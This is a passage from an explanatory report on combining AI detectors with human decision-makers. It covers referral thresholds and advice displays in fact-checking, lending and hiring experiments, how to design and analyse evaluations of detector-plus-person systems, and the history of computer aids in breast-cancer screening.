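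Radiologists in an earlier study by some of the same researchers had the opposite problem. In a simple model of how people combine independent evidence, each source should have a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, while the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26.

A yes/no decision depends mainly on the ratio of the weights. Relative to their own evidence, the fact-checkers gave the model half its proper weight, about the same shortfall as in the dot experiments, while the radiologists gave the AI less than a third of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Two studies of such different tasks are not enough to settle this. The fact-checkers were still overconfident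 even though they received feedback after every answer, so feedback does not reliably correct overconfidence.

Because people underuse the probability, a designer might exaggerate it, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise aided people's accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if they kept treating the figures as true probabilities. Once they learned what the figures really meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, so the designer would have discarded information without a lasting gain in accuracy.

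### What happens when the detector improves

V describes the people, so Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it to estimate how a better model would change the design. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
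| Best split between model and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements referred to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the newer model, people would still judge about one statement in seven but would add almost nothing to accuracy. Most of the referred statements lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the model. Letting aided people judge every statement would raise accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with GPT-4o but lower it by 3.4 points with Sol.

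Nobody tested people with Sol's probabilities, so the calculation assumes that people are as accurate when Sol gives a probability of 0.5 as they were when GPT-4o did. Statements that are still doubtful after Sol has searched the web may also be harder for people, in which case the calculation overestimates even the small remaining gain. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

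### When less detailed advice works better

In the fact-checking experiment, showing people one of three average probabilities helped them as much as showing the exact figure. In a lending experiment, a cruder message did better than the exact figure. For *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 US loan specialists decide on real loan applications with known outcomes, and paid them a bonus for each correct decision. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions.

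| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Less information can help people who give the detector too little weight. For example, a specialist with a poor impression of an applicant might approve the loan only if the AI's probability is at least 70%. The AI's figure is 55%, and approval would be the right decision. If the specialist sees the 55%, they will refuse. If they see only "above 50%", and the applicants with that message have an average probability of 80%, they will approve. Pooling the doubtful case with stronger ones moves the specialist towards the decision that the AI's evidence supports.

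The message also leaves out useful detail, so it helps only if the specialist would have used that detail poorly. That was the case here. The AI had access to everything in the application, and the specialists had no other useful evidence. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, well above the accuracy in any of the five conditions. In such a setting, the best display is the one that makes people agree with the detector most often. The fact-checking results were similar. Agarwal and colleagues found that a two-way message split at about 0.52 would make their participants agree with the model most often.

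The yes/no message also saved about three seconds per application compared with the exact probability. Even so, when the specialists could choose at the end, 69 preferred the exact probability, 45 preferred a yes/no message and 35 preferred no AI.

Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that personal thresholds would add another 2.5 percentage points on average. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial to compare such thresholds with the common one. In the fact-checking data, however, separate cutoffs for better and worse fact-checkers would have raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the design that showed them the probability.

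Advice can also work better if the designer allows for what people already know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, ran a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant judged 25 fictitious applicants and knew the job each applicant wanted, while the program had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. An ideal decision-maker using only the job or only the personality type would be right 76% of the time. Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and knew how their program worked.

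| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for each personality type | 76.2% |
| The same, but no advice on doubtful types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for each type, ignoring engineers | 81.6% |
| The same, but no advice on doubtful types | 80.1% |

Ignoring the engineers improved the program's advice because people could already see that engineers were good, and often overruled the program about them. Most applicants of one personality type were good, but only because the type included engineers. The ordinary program recommended hiring everyone of that type, which was usually wrong for the sales and communications applicants, the ones people needed advice about.

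Withholding advice on doubtful types helped with the ordinary program, but not once the program ignored engineers. In theory, this last version was the best, and an ideal person using it would have made only one mistake in 25. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complex advice was harder to use. They also cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, which found that people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time.

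Outside a game, a designer rarely knows so precisely what people know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a designer who has only records of unaided decisions could train the program on people's mistakes instead of on outcomes alone. This works if people are more willing to take advice in the cases where they tend to be wrong, but overconfident people may not be.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm gives more information than a yes/no message but less than an exact probability. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarm displays" on people who were tracking a target while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. They concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their mental load. Busy operators could plausibly benefit, because they can leave the weaker alarms until later.

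Later evidence for graded alarms is mixed. Strength ratings made no difference in the dot-colour experiments, where people had only one task. In Zhou's baggage-screening experiment, participants used both yes/no alarms and four-level warnings from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Their d′ rose with each step in reliability when they used yes/no alarms, but with graded warnings it rose from 70% to 80% and then fell at 90%. Zhou's explanation is that graded warnings from a very accurate aid only complicate the decision. However, the 80% and 90% results came from different groups of six people, so the fall may reflect who happened to be in each group.

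People's preferences followed a similar pattern. When the aid was 70% reliable, they preferred the graded warnings. When it was 90% reliable, they were most willing to rely on a third design, referral with a single threshold, in which the aid hid the images it classified as safe and showed only those it classified as dangerous.

Much of the disagreement about displays seems to come from how much people knew that the detector did not.

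| Study | People's extra evidence | Best display for people who decide every case | Accuracy with that display | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Some, from web searches | Exact probability or three levels | 72% | 73% |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | None of use | Yes/no, split at 50% | 74% | 82% |
| McLaughlin and Spiess | The applicant's job | Advice that ignores the engineers | 82% | 76% |

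When people have little evidence of their own but have to make the decision, a yes/no message at the detector's own best threshold is a sensible starting point. When they have a lot of evidence, the designer should find out which cases they already judge well and tailor the advice to the other cases. The studies differed in other ways, including whether the participants were professionals, so a designer should test the display on the people who will use it.

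### Learning which cases to refer

A rule based on V uses only the detector's probability, but two cases with the same probability may not be equally hard for a person. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a more flexible method, which trains a program to answer "signal", "noise" or "refer" using past cases for which both the true state and a person's answer are known. Ideally, the program refers a case when the person is more likely to be right than the program, given everything the program can observe about the case. If past fact-checkers did well on sport and badly on chemistry, the program could refer a doubtful statement about sport and decide an equally doubtful one about chemistry.

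Agarwal and colleagues object that this kind of method treats people's accuracy as fixed, although it can change once the program removes some cases. Their example is a model that is allowed to accept statements as true but not to reject any. They estimate that it should accept every statement above 0.58 and refer the rest. Unaided people in the second stage were right on 61.2% of the statements it would refer, but they were judging a mixture in which 65% of statements were true. If they knew that the model had already accepted most of the true ones, they would be more suspicious, and V predicts that they would be right 65.3% of the time. A program trained on the lower figure would refer too few cases.

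The 65.3% is only a prediction, but the test with three average probabilities gives more direct evidence. Based on unaided judgements, people would be expected to be right on 61% of the statements in the lowest group, but they were right on 73% when they saw the average for that group. This is a good argument against relying on old records, but a weaker one against learned referral in general, because an organisation can introduce a first version of the rule, record how people decide under it, and train the program again.

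Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that, in their data, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if somebody approved the loan. If a program rejects applicants automatically, the lender will never get evidence that a rejection was wrong unless it approves a few of these applicants anyway and accepts the losses.

### Reasons to keep a person on every decision

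Some organisations cannot or do not want to automate even the clear cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe several reasons for this in US lending, as the law stood in 2025. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, run programs that sort applications into categories such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible". The lender must still check the borrower's documents, and is liable for a loan that breaks the rules even if the program recommended it. A rejected applicant may also sue for discrimination, and the lender will find it hard to defend a decision nobody can explain. In medicine, clinicians remain liable for their decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some automated systems.

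These reasons can justify some loss of accuracy, but the organisation should know how large the loss is. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower when people decided everything with the model's help than with the best split. The estimated loss with GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points. In the lending experiment, even with the best display, the specialists were 8 points less accurate than the AI alone.

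Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the person's role. If the law requires somebody to take responsibility, a yes/no message may satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy. If the aim is to give people a hearing, a review for anyone who objects might serve them better than a few seconds of attention to every file. If staff approve whatever the detector recommends, the organisation pays for their time but gets little real oversight.

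Even when a person must decide every case, some cases can get less attention than others. In a lawsuit over one of its scoring programs, the bank Wells Fargo said it used the program to sort applicants by risk and send the riskier ones to more experienced staff. An organisation could use the two thresholds in a similar way, giving cases at either end of the scale a brief check and cases between the thresholds a thorough review.

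## Measuring the detector and the person together

Calculations can narrow the choice of thresholds and displays, but the best choice depends on how people respond to them, and this varies too much between jobs to be assumed. An organisation therefore has to test the detector with the people who will use it. It should decide beforehand what counts as an improvement, because a detector can raise the hit rate without helping anyone tell signal from noise.

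### Choosing the outcome

The main outcome should be the average cost of the final decisions at the real job's base rate, even if the test set contains a larger share of signals. The calculation is the same as for a detector that decides alone, but it uses the hit and false-alarm rates of the final decisions and adds the cost of staff time.

The results should also give d′ and the threshold c separately. Suppose that staff working alone have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and that with the detector these rise to 80% and 16.7%. Staff find more signals with the detector, but d′ is 1.81 in both conditions, so they could have got the same result without it by being more lenient. If 1% of cases are signals and a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the change does more harm than good. Among 10,000 cases, it prevents ten misses, which would be as bad as 500 false alarms, but adds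 about 660 false alarms.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Three groups got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, a fourth got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a fifth got no help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people with a recommendation had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without help, so they accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The tools-only group had roughly the same threshold as the group without help.

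Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. The shift is harmful only if it moves people away from the threshold that the consequences of errors justify. People without help were very strict, with a threshold of about 1.16, so a somewhat lower one would have been an improvement in a job where misses do a lot of harm.

### Three arms and more than one threshold

The test needs three conditions: the person alone, the detector alone, and the person with the detector. Comparing the pair with the person alone shows whether staff should have the detector, and comparing the pair with the detector alone shows whether staff should still make these decisions. The test should also include at least two detector thresholds, because the threshold that works best for the detector alone may not be best for the pair.

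In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 cases are signals. The total harm from errors is measured in false alarms, and each miss counts as 20.

| Arm | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 500 | 1.89 | 0.69 | 1,300 |
| Detector alone, strict | 73 | 290 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 830 |
| Detector alone, lenient | 88 | 880 | 2.52 | 0.09 | 1,120 |
| Person with strict detector | 74 | 150 | 2.81 | 0.76 | 670 |
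| Person with lenient detector | 83 | 260 | 2.89 | 0.49 | 600 |

A company that tested only the detector would choose the strict setting, which costs 830 instead of 1,120. With a person making the final decision, the lenient setting is better because staff reject most of its extra false alarms but find few of the signals that the strict setting misses. The two columns before the cost help explain the difference. With the lenient setting, the pair has a slightly higher d′ and an overall threshold closer to the best value for these costs, about 0.56.

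The lenient setting produces 968 alarms and the strict one 363, so counting staff time could reverse this result. The strict setting would be better if the time spent on each alarm were weighted at more than about 12% of a false alarm.

A test on real cases would have to be very large to show such a difference. If a team used different cases at each setting, it would need about 330 signals per setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 74% from one of 83% at the 5% significance level. At a base rate of 1%, that requires about 33,000 cases per setting. Most tests therefore use sets of cases with extra signals and have several people judge the same cases.

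### Who judges which cases, and when the advice appears

Medical imaging has the most developed rules for such tests. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which detection programs companies may sell to radiologists. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians, called readers, interpret a set of cases with and without the program.

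In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case in both conditions. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, because an unusually good reader or an unusually hard case affects both conditions alike. An alternative design uses the same cases but different readers in each condition. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, this suits situations where each reader is trained for only one condition. The alternative design needs more readers because differences in skill between the two groups no longer cancel out.

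A study can also divide the cases among readers. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each looked for prostate cancer in 30 of the 480 cases. In the first session, they read half of their cases with the AI and half without. Four weeks later, they read the same cases with the conditions swapped, so each reader's results with and without the AI covered the same cases. But 16 times 30 is 480, so each case apparently had only one reader, and a reader's poor results could be due to weak skill or a difficult set of cases.

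The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases. The gap is necessary when the program's output is available from the start of each reading. If the program is only meant to be used as a second opinion, readers can record an answer without the output, then see the output and revise their answer in the same session.

Recording a person's answer before showing the detector's advice is quick, and it shows which decisions changed after the advice, for better or worse. But the person also gets a second look at the case, which may account for some of the improvement. A control group that looks twice without advice would show how much. People may also be less willing to change an answer they have already given, so results from this order may not apply when the advice is shown from the start. The test should use the order that staff will use at work.

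Even a well-designed reading study may underestimate what people can add, because it can leave out independent evidence they would have in practice. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, point out that readers often see only the images, while a doctor in a clinic may also have the patient's history and other test results.

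### Why readers and cases are both samples

The FDA suggests asking each reader for a practical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then for a rating on a finer scale. The decisions give the hit and false-alarm rates. The ratings give an ROC curve for each reader in each condition, and the analyst compares the average areas under the curves. The analyst needs both the rates and the areas, because an area does not depend on any one threshold and can stay the same while the decisions change.

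A hospital that buys the detector will use it with other readers and other patients, so the margin of error has to allow for chance in the selection of both. Suppose that every reader judges every signal case with and without the detector. The gain in hit rate then varies for three reasons: some readers gain more than others, the detector helps more with some cases than others, and individual readers respond unpredictably to individual cases. If the variances from these three sources are V_R, V_C and V_RC, then with R readers and C signal cases, the variance of the average gain is

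V_R/R + V_C/C + V_RC/(R × C)

Suppose there are five readers and 100 signal cases, and the three standard deviations are 5, 20 and 30 percentage points. The standard error of the average gain is 3.3 points. An analyst who treated these five readers as the only ones that mattered would leave out the first term and get 2.4 points. An average gain of 5 points would then look statistically significant (5/2.4 = 2.1), although it is not significant under the full calculation (5/3.3 = 1.5).

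Adding cases cannot solve this problem. With five readers and 1,000 signal cases, the standard error would still be 2.4 points, and no number of cases could bring it below 2.2. Twenty readers with the original 100 cases would give about the same standard error as five readers with 1,000.

In practice, analysts have to estimate these variances from the data. Petrick and colleagues list several established methods, some of which come with free software. One of them, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws random sets of readers and cases from the study and recalculates the gain each time. Most of the methods work for hit and false-alarm rates as well as for the area under the ROC curve.

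### When the detector is right and when it is wrong

An average gain mixes the cases in which the detector helped people with those in which it misled them. Suppose people are right 85% of the time alone, and the detector is right 93% of the time. With its help, people are right on 95% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong, so their overall accuracy is 0.93 × 95% + 0.07 × 50% = 91.9%. This is a gain of almost 7 points, but people have become much worse at the cases the detector gets wrong, which are the ones for which an organisation might want a human check.

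The analyst should go further and separate true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Suppose that the last row of the invented table breaks down like this:

| Detector's output | Signal cases in which staff act | Noise cases in which staff act | Staff's d′ | Staff's c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 79 of 88 | 174 of 880 | 2.12 | −0.21 |
| Silence | 4 of 12 | 86 of 9,020 | 1.91 | 1.39 |

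Staff alone had a d′ of 1.89, so they were not noticeably less perceptive when the detector was silent, and they may have looked a little more carefully after an alarm. Their two thresholds were 1.60 apart. For an ideal person with a d′ of 1.89, the gap would be 2.29, so staff shifted about 70% as far as they should have. The company therefore has more to gain from teaching staff how much weight to give the detector than from telling them to concentrate when it is silent.

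A test of a detector should include people who follow its wrong advice, because leaving them out would make the detector and person together look safer than they are. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes with the help of aids. They excluded four people who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid gave wrong advice, because they thought these people were not really doing the task. That may be reasonable in a study of how people process information, but in a test of a detector, these people's errors are part of the result.

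### Test sets with too many signals

A person's hit and false-alarm rates depend on how many signals a test set contains, while a detector's do not, as long as the cases are otherwise similar. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues first examined this in visual search and found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

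In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 expert radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

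| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The d′ values calculated from these rates are rough, because the clinic figures pool 14 people who may have had different thresholds. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, but Evans and colleagues doubt that greater motivation explains the result, because radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

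*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's thresholds were stricter when targets were rare. The difference was 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14) in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The effect on d′ was 0.13 and not significant. The smaller studies tended to find larger threshold shifts, so the true average may be below 1.80.

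A stricter threshold is the right response to rarer signals, so the shift is not a mistake in itself. An ideal reader with a d′ of 1.79 who weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both settings would have raised c by about 2.6 between the laboratory and the clinic, far more than the radiologists did. But an evaluator cannot predict the clinical results from the laboratory ones. For example, a detector that found half of the cancers radiologists miss would add 6 percentage points to the hit rate in the laboratory and 15 in the clinic.

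Extra signals also make people more willing to act on alarms, because more of the alarms are true. In the invented example, 91% of the lenient detector's alarms are true when half of the cases are signals, but only 9% are true at the real base rate of 1%.

Studies commonly hide the share of signals from the readers, a precaution that *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists among the features of a good study. But readers can guess the share from the cases, and feedback makes guessing easier. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. A test for a workplace without such feedback should therefore not provide it.

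A sensible compromise is to compare d′ between the arms on a test set with many signals, and then measure thresholds and costs in a trial at the real base rate. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could add known cases to the daily workload as a routine check, which would give a steady supply of signals whose true state is certain. However, they found this difficult to set up, because they had to invent patient names and records and make sure that no fictitious report entered the official files.

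### Truth checked only for flagged cases

Workplaces usually do a thorough check only on flagged cases, and this partial verification hides misses. If a hospital biopsies only the patients whose scans staff judge suspicious, every cancer it confirms is a hit, and the hit rate appears to be 100%.

Suppose the company in the invented example checks every case flagged by the lenient detector or by staff. It will learn about the 88 signals that the detector flagged and the four others that staff found, but not about the eight that both missed. The pair's hit rate will then look like 83 out of 92, or 90%, when it is really 83%. The detector's own hit rate will look like 96% instead of 88%.

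The company can correct this by checking a random sample of the unflagged cases and giving each one extra weight. If it checks one in ten, each signal in the sample counts as ten. This estimate is very uncertain when signals are rare. The company would check about 894 of the 8,942 unflagged cases, and there is a 43% chance that the sample would include none of the eight missed signals. It can improve the estimate by checking a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where missed signals are most likely, and giving each of those cases less weight.

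Later outcomes can also show what the correct answer was. Evans and colleagues counted a mammogram as clear only if the woman showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Researchers often look for missed cancers by re-examining the earlier scans of women who were later diagnosed. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the share of missed cancers from such reviews range from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the reviewer knows about the later cancer. Reviewers should therefore see these scans mixed with others and without the diagnosis.

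### Changes over time and differences between people

People need practice to learn how good a detector is, so a short test may underestimate it. In the experiment by Douer and Meyer, participants made 50 decisions with each detector before the 50 that counted. People may also lose interest, and those who double-checked every alarm in the first week may have stopped by the third month. An organisation should plot the results by week and continue the test until they are stable. Throughout the test, it should also have staff judge some cases without the detector, because otherwise it cannot tell whether their own skills are declining.

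Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, four radiologists looked for lung nodules both alone and with the findings of a trained radiographer, who served as the detector. Their average hit rate rose from 77.5% alone to 90.8% with the findings.

| Radiologist | Hit rate alone | Hit rate with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
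| A | 78.9% | 90.4% | +11.5 |
| B | 79.8% | 98.2% | +18.4 |
| C | 62.2% | 84.5% | +22.3 |
| D | 89.2% | 90.1% | +0.9 |

Radiologists A, B and C made more hits with help but also more false alarms, so some of their improvement may have come from a more lenient threshold. D, the most accurate radiologist, gained almost nothing in hits but made fewer false alarms, and so may have benefited in a way that the hit rate does not measure.

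An organisation should look for people who do worse with the detector, but it should not trust a single result. Suppose 20 people each judge 100 signals alone and 100 different signals with the detector, and their true hit rate is 80% either way. About four of them will appear to lose 5 percentage points or more by chance. A second round with new cases would show which losses are real.

### Other measures of the pair

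Efficiency compares the pair's performance with that of an ideal pair. A common version is the square of the ratio of actual to ideal combined d′, where the ideal comes from one of the benchmark models described earlier. It shows how much room there is to improve performance through better training or a better display.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much the person contributes to the outcome. It uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. Entropy is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If X is the person's decision and Y is the detector's output, the person's share of the responsibility is

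responsibility = entropy of X when Y is known / entropy of X when Y is unknown

Suppose the detector alarms in half of all cases, and the person acts after 90% of alarms and 10% of silences. If we don't know the detector's output, the person's decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If we do know the output, 0.47 bits remain, so the person's share is 47%. Someone who always obeys the detector has a share of 0%, and someone who ignores it has a share of 100%.

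In their later experiment, Douer and Meyer compared the share people should have with the share they took. Sixty students, helped by a red or green cue, judged whether rectangles came from a group of long ones or a group of short ones.

| Person's d′ | Detector's d′ | Ideal share | Actual share | Ideal combined d′ | Actual combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
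| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Efficiency cannot replace a comparison with the detector alone. In the second row, people took almost four times their ideal share, and the combined d′ was lower than the detector's own. Yet efficiency was 76%, about the same as in the last row, where the person and detector together did better than either alone.

The responsibility measure is useful when a law or policy requires a human in the loop. An ideal share of 12% means that even a perfectly rational person would have little influence on the decisions. But a high share doesn't mean that the person improves the decisions, since someone who ignored the detector and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

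After an accident, an investigator may also want to judge a single decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, mention the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. They propose rating how reasonable an action was by e^(−L), where L is the expected loss from choosing it instead of the best action, given what the person knew at the time. The best action gets a rating of 1. The other ratings depend on the units of L. If L is $1,000, the rating is 0.37 when L is measured in thousands of dollars and practically zero when it is measured in dollars. Investigators therefore need to agree on a scale before they use the formula to judge someone's decision.

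Neither efficiency nor responsibility shows whether the detector saves time. Zhang and colleagues used the capacity coefficient, which compares how quickly people respond with and without the aid. If G(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t, then

capacity at time t = ln G(t) without the aid / ln G(t) with the aid

If people have answered 50% of cases within one second without the aid and 60% with it, the capacity coefficient is ln 0.5/ln 0.6 = 1.36. A value above 1 means that the aid speeds people up, and a value below 1 means that reading the advice slows them down. The coefficient can show that an aid speeds up quick decisions but not slow ones, which an average response time can't. In the shape-sorting experiment it was generally about 1 when the advice was correct, so even correct advice did not make people process the shapes more efficiently. The formula uses only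 response times, so accuracy has to be reported with it.

Another approach treats the detector's errors as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring how well an overseer distinguishes an AI system's wrong outputs from its right ones, and how readily the overseer reports an error. Rejecting a wrong output counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise there is no correct answer to compare with the person's.

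Counting false alarms is essential. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test of how well people check AI work rewards them simply for being suspicious if it counts only the errors they catch. It recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that people who reject everything unusual lose points.

A single score for how often staff catch the detector's errors can still mislead when most of the errors are of one kind. In the invented example, the lenient detector makes 880 false alarms and 12 misses. Staff correct 710 of these 892 errors, or about 80%, but they correct only four of the 12 misses, and each miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The analyst should therefore calculate the overseer's hit rate separately for cases where the detector raised an alarm and cases where it did not.

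### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

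When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection used the same procedure for several tasks. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people only 55% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

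This fits the earlier calculations, in which people who give the detector too little weight lose the most when it is much better than they are. But part of the average shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When people and AI are about equally good, which of them scores higher in an experiment is a matter of chance, and the higher score tends to be slightly too high.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

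Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. So were explanations from the AI, at least in comparison with people alone, although explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier review. These associations may not be causal, because the studies also differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

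Neither average can predict the result for a particular detector, because results varied widely between experiments in both reviews and many of the tasks, such as writing, did not involve detecting signals. In the newer collection, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone. Without that result, a comparison can show whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

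## What breast screening shows

Mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, is the largest practical test of how people and detectors work together. US regulators approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998, and researchers have since compared well over a million readings with and without such aids. The early programs brought no clear benefit, but in a recent Swedish trial, radiologists using a newer program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

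### The screening task

Few women who attend screening have cancer, about seven in a thousand in the Swedish trial. A radiologist, called a reader, examines the images and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. In the US one reader usually decides. European programmes generally use two readers for each woman and settle difficult cases in a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per thousand women.

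A false alarm here is a recall of a woman without cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that such recalls cause anxiety and sometimes lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. A miss may leave the cancer to grow until it causes symptoms. Cancers found between two screenings, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis. According to Lång and colleagues, 20–30% of them already showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A hit can also do harm, because some women are treated for very early cancers that would never have caused them problems.

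Countries set very different thresholds. Before seven US facilities introduced computer aids, their radiologists caught 80.4% of cancers and recalled 9.8% of women without cancer. Swedish readers without AI caught 73.8% and recalled 1.5%. If the evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the US threshold would be optimal if a miss were as bad as about 120 false recalls, and the Swedish threshold would be optimal if a miss were as bad as about 17. These two estimates are rough, partly because the follow-up lasted one year in the US and about two in Sweden.

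### The first computer prompts

The early programs marked suspicious-looking spots with prompts. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that developers typically tested the programs on sets of mammograms with many cancers. The results were promising, and by 2008 US radiologists used prompts for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Kunar cites an estimated cost of over $400 million a year.

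Two large comparisons in ordinary US practice gave these results:

| Comparison | Hit rate without / with prompts | False-alarm rate without / with | d′ without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after they introduced prompts, 1998–2002 | 80.4% / 84.0% | 9.8% / 12.8% | 2.15 / 2.13 |
| 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% / 85.3% | 8.6% / 8.4% | 2.51 / 2.43 |

In the seven facilities, radiologists became more lenient but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The false-alarm rate clearly rose, and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth. The hit rate also rose, but this could be chance, since only 156 women in the group with prompts had cancer. Even if the increase was real, each additional cancer detected came with about 160 additional false recalls.

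The second comparison covered about 626,000 mammograms, and prompts improved none of the measures. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand examinations with or without prompts. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with prompts made no difference, so inexperience with them does not explain the result. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without prompts, the hit rate was lower with them. But the comparison was not randomized, and these radiologists typically used prompts for over 90% of examinations, so the few they read without prompts may have been unusual.

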